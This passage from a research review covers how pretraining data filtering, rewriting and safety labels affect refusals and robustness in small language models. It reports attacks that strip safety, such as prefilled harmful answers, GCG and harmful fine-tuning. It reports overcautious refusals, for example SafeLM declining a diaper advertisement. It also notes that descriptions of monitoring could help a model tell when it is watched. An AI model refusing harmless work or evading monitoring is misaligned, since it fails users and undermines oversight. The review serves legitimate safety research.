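Rathi and Radford tested refusals in their 1.8-billion-parameter models, whose training data they had filtered to remove medical content. After ordinary chat training, they trained the models to refuse health questions in one sentence and to answer general questions from Alpaca normally. They then tested the models on new questions of both kinds and used Claude Sonnet 4 to identify the refusals. They repeated the refusal training with three random seeds.

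| Pretraining data | Refusals of medical questions | Refusals of ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|
| Medical tokens replaced with a placeholder | About twice the unfiltered model's rate | No notable increase |
| Medical tokens visible but not used as targets | Slightly below the unfiltered model's rate | Few |
| Medical documents removed | Only slightly more often than ordinary questions | Almost as often as medical questions |

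Filtering made refusals easier to teach only when the model never saw the medical words at all. The model trained without medical documents did not learn well which requests to refuse. This would be a serious fault in a product, because the model would refuse harmless requests.

Rathi and Radford think their results are compatible with those on toxicity. A model trained with token removal has hardly seen medical words, so it can learn to refuse whatever looks unfamiliar. Toxicity is harder to judge because abusive posts consist mostly of words the model has seen in harmless text. To learn to refuse these posts, it has to recognize how people use the words.

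They tested this explanation by training simple classifiers on the models' activations. The classifiers were only slightly worse at telling medical tokens from others on the filtered models than on the unfiltered one, and the gap closed as models grew. On the filtered models, they were much worse at telling neurology from infectious disease. We would expect this if those models recognize medical text mainly by its unfamiliarity.

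But these tests do not fully explain the refusals. If unfamiliarity made medical text easier to recognize, the filtered models should have been better than the unfiltered one at identifying it, but they were slightly worse. Token removal may instead have helped because the filtered model had few medical answers to give, while refusal training had to overcome the unfiltered model's habit of answering medical questions. Neither explanation shows why removing documents made refusals less selective than no filtering.

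Refusing whatever is unfamiliar would also have practical drawbacks. A developer may want a model to explain how vaccines work but not how to make a virus more infectious, so the model must distinguish between requests in the same field. Rathi and Radford acknowledge that their filtering does not allow such fine control. A model might also refuse harmless questions that contain unfamiliar words, which are rare in Alpaca questions.

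Training the model on medical articles could also end its refusals, because making medical words familiar could remove the cue for refusing while restoring the missing knowledge. Rathi and Radford measured how quickly the knowledge returned, but not whether the refusals lasted.

### Rewriting harmful text

A developer can also keep the information in harmful pages but change how the pages present it. *Safety Pretraining* tested this on models with 1.7 billion parameters. The researchers scored web pages from 0 (safe) to 5 and treated each page according to its score.

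1. They kept the safest pages as they were.
2. They had Llama 3.1 8B rewrite pages with scores of 1 to 3 to explain the subject and its dangers. One example turns a web page about a postcard of a lynching into a conversation in which a parent explains to a child what happened.
3. They turned the most harmful pages into conversations in which someone asks for help with something harmful and gets a polite refusal with reasons.
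4. They turned those conversations into articles about why such behaviour is wrong, which they call moral education.
5. They inserted a warning marker at random places in unsafe text. When the finished model writes, a search method called SafeBeam can drop the half of the possible continuations that are most likely to lead to the marker.

All the models then received the same kind of instruction training, which included safety examples. Afterward, they all complied with almost no harmful requests, so a developer who stopped testing there would have seen no benefit from the changes to pretraining. The differences appeared after the researchers trained the models further on GSM8K, a harmless set of math problems.

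| Pretraining data | Harmful requests that succeeded after mathematics training |
|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 38.8% |
| Safest pages only | 43.8% |
| Safest pages and rewritten pages | 33.6% |
| The same, with refusals | 25.1% |
| The same, with moral education | 20.0% |
| The same, with warning markers | About 8% |

The second row is the only one that tests filtering alone. The researchers conclude that training only on safe pages makes a model less safe because it never learns how to respond to harmful material. But a five-point difference is weak evidence, since runs in the earlier study of seven chat models typically varied by about that much when only the random seed changed. The experiment better supports the claim that filtering did not help than the claim that it did harm.

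The improvement from the additions was much larger. Part of it may come from repeated exposure to refusals throughout pretraining. When the researchers used the markers only during instruction training, about 30% of harmful requests succeeded after the mathematics training, almost four times as many as with markers in pretraining.

The researchers found no increase in refusals of harmless requests that sound harmful, but *Beyond Safe Data* later found that SafeLM, the model they released, refused too much. For example, it declined to write a diaper advertisement on the grounds that it couldn't promote children's products. It also followed only 13% of instructions on a test of precise formatting and wording, compared with 27% for an ordinary model. The two models also differ in fine-tuning and amount of pretraining, so the rewritten data may not be the cause.

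### When to introduce safety data

*Safety Pretraining* used its rewritten text from the start. Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, compared this with starting later. They trained four models of the same size on 600 billion tokens. For three of them, they added the rewritten pages and refusals to the safe pages after 0%, 20% or 60% of the tokens. They trained the fourth only on safe pages.

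With ordinary sampling, the models that started getting safety data after 20% or 60% of pretraining complied with the fewest harmful requests, both before and after instruction training. Before instruction training, the model trained only on safe pages was the least safe. After further training on mathematics, starting the safety data at about 20% gave the best results. With SafeBeam, starting at the beginning of pretraining worked best, probably because the model had more time to learn which text the warning marker goes with. But SafeBeam resisted GCG attacks better when the safety data started at 20% or 60%.

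These results do not isolate the effect of timing, because models that started on safety data later were also trained on less of it. Sam and colleagues acknowledge this but point out that more safety data did not consistently produce a safer model. The fourth model does not show that filtering is harmful either, because its pretraining data, unlike the others', lacked both harmful material in any form and examples of refusals.

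The models that started later also did worse on factual questions. Accuracy on TriviaQA was 12.7% for a start at the beginning of training, 10.0% for a start 20% of the way through, and 5.8% for a start at 60%. The model trained only on safe pages scored 6.0%. The average over seven benchmarks varied much less, from 35.6% to 37.2%, which is why Sam and colleagues report no obvious loss of ability. Removing unsafe pages may still have removed many ordinary facts that the rewritten pages preserved.

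### Harmful answers from safe text

Even safe text can teach a model to give harmful answers. *Beyond Safe Data* shows this in an artificial world of invented drugs, where each drug, or pair of drugs, leads to a good or bad outcome. Saying that a drug causes heart failure counts as safe, because patients need to know about side effects, but answering a request for a drug that causes heart failure counts as harmful.

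In one experiment, researchers removed every statement that went from a bad outcome to a drug and trained a 135-million-parameter model on the rest. The model could still learn which drugs cause heart failure, and it could learn to go from outcome to drug using the good outcomes. It learned to refuse direct harmful requests, but after further training on safe examples it gave the harmful answer 43.2% of the time. When the researchers rewrote the harmful statements as warnings instead of removing them, the rate was higher, at 62.0%.

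Removing every mention of a bad outcome brought harmful answers close to zero, but it also cut accuracy on permitted questions from 73.5% to 53.9%. That drop is partly a result of the experiment's design, because the permitted questions included side effects absent from the model's training data.

### Safety reflections

The researchers' own method leaves such facts in the corpus and adds labels, which they call safety reflections, to teach the model to check its writing as it goes and stop if it becomes harmful. They split each document into segments of up to about 100 words and used a small classifier to assess each one. After a safe segment, they inserted a short label marking it as safe. After an unsafe one, they inserted a label naming the type of harm, followed by the marker that ends a text.

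They trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens this way and added the same kind of labels to the fine-tuning data. To find out which stage mattered, they also tried using the labels in only one stage. The table shows how often the models complied when an attacker supplied the first few characters of a harmful answer.

| Where the labels appeared | Unsafe answers |
|---|---|
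| Nowhere | 64.2% |
| Pretraining only | 65.5% |
| Fine-tuning only | 17.7% |
| Both | 7.5% |

Most of the improvement came from fine-tuning, and labels in pretraining helped only when fine-tuning also used them. The model caught 91.2% of unsafe responses with labels in both stages, compared with 80.4% with labels only in fine-tuning. The gap was smaller in larger models, up to four billion parameters, so they may need less exposure in pretraining to learn the same distinction.

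How well the method survives further training depends on who controls the model. In the first setting tested, a company lets customers fine-tune its model but keeps the weights. The company can mix about 30 examples from the model's original fine-tuning data into the customer's data and make every answer begin with a reflection. With both measures, the model gave unsafe answers to none of the harmful requests after training on mathematics and to 7% after training on harmful examples. Without them, the figures were 20.75% and 79.5%. The method therefore offers little protection against someone who downloads the weights and trains on harmful examples.

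### Knowledge, behaviour and recognition

O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models resisted retraining on biology. The researchers ask why filtering seems to give lasting protection against scientific knowledge but not against toxicity or attempts to comply with harmful requests. A likely reason is that scientific knowledge depends on the training data in a different way than these behaviors do.

Filtering can remove much of a model's knowledge of virology, but not its ability to be abusive or its habit of doing what users ask. A model can learn most facts about a virus only from text that states or implies them. Insults need only ordinary words, and the model that Li and colleagues trained without 4chan posts still produced toxic text. Complying with requests is even more general, because all instruction training rewards it. Trying to filter out these behaviors may only make the model worse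 at recognizing when to stop.

A model that recognizes harmful text does not necessarily behave well. In Sam and colleagues' experiment, models given safety data from the start separated safe from harmful text most clearly in their activations, but models given it later were safer under ordinary sampling. Guo and colleagues' fine-tuned models likewise seemed to keep their internal representation of harmful content after they had stopped refusing. A filter that weakens recognition might therefore reduce safety less than tests of recognition suggest.

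Most of the results are compatible once we separate these three things. The exception is document filtering in Rathi and Radford's experiment, which removed knowledge, as token removal did, but made refusals harder to teach. Document filtering is the more common method, and O'Brien and colleagues used it, so it would be useful to repeat the refusal test on their biology models. All the models in these alignment experiments had at most four billion parameters, and the best share of toxic text is probably different for large models.

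Developers may want to treat knowledge and behaviour differently even within one subject. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) considers text about AI systems. A model trained without such text has seen little or nothing about how AI behaves when the stakes are high, so it probably doesn't know why deceiving its developers would be harmful. The paper therefore recommends giving models examples to learn from and filtering selectively. Detailed descriptions of how developers monitor a model's reasoning might be worth removing, for instance, because they could help a model work out when someone is watching.

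A developer could do the same with virology by removing laboratory methods and keeping general text about epidemics and why some research is dangerous. The model might then recognize a request to make a virus more infectious without knowing how to do it. No published experiment appears to have tested this combination. The artificial world of drugs suggests it could fail if a capable model works out the missing methods from the facts that remain.
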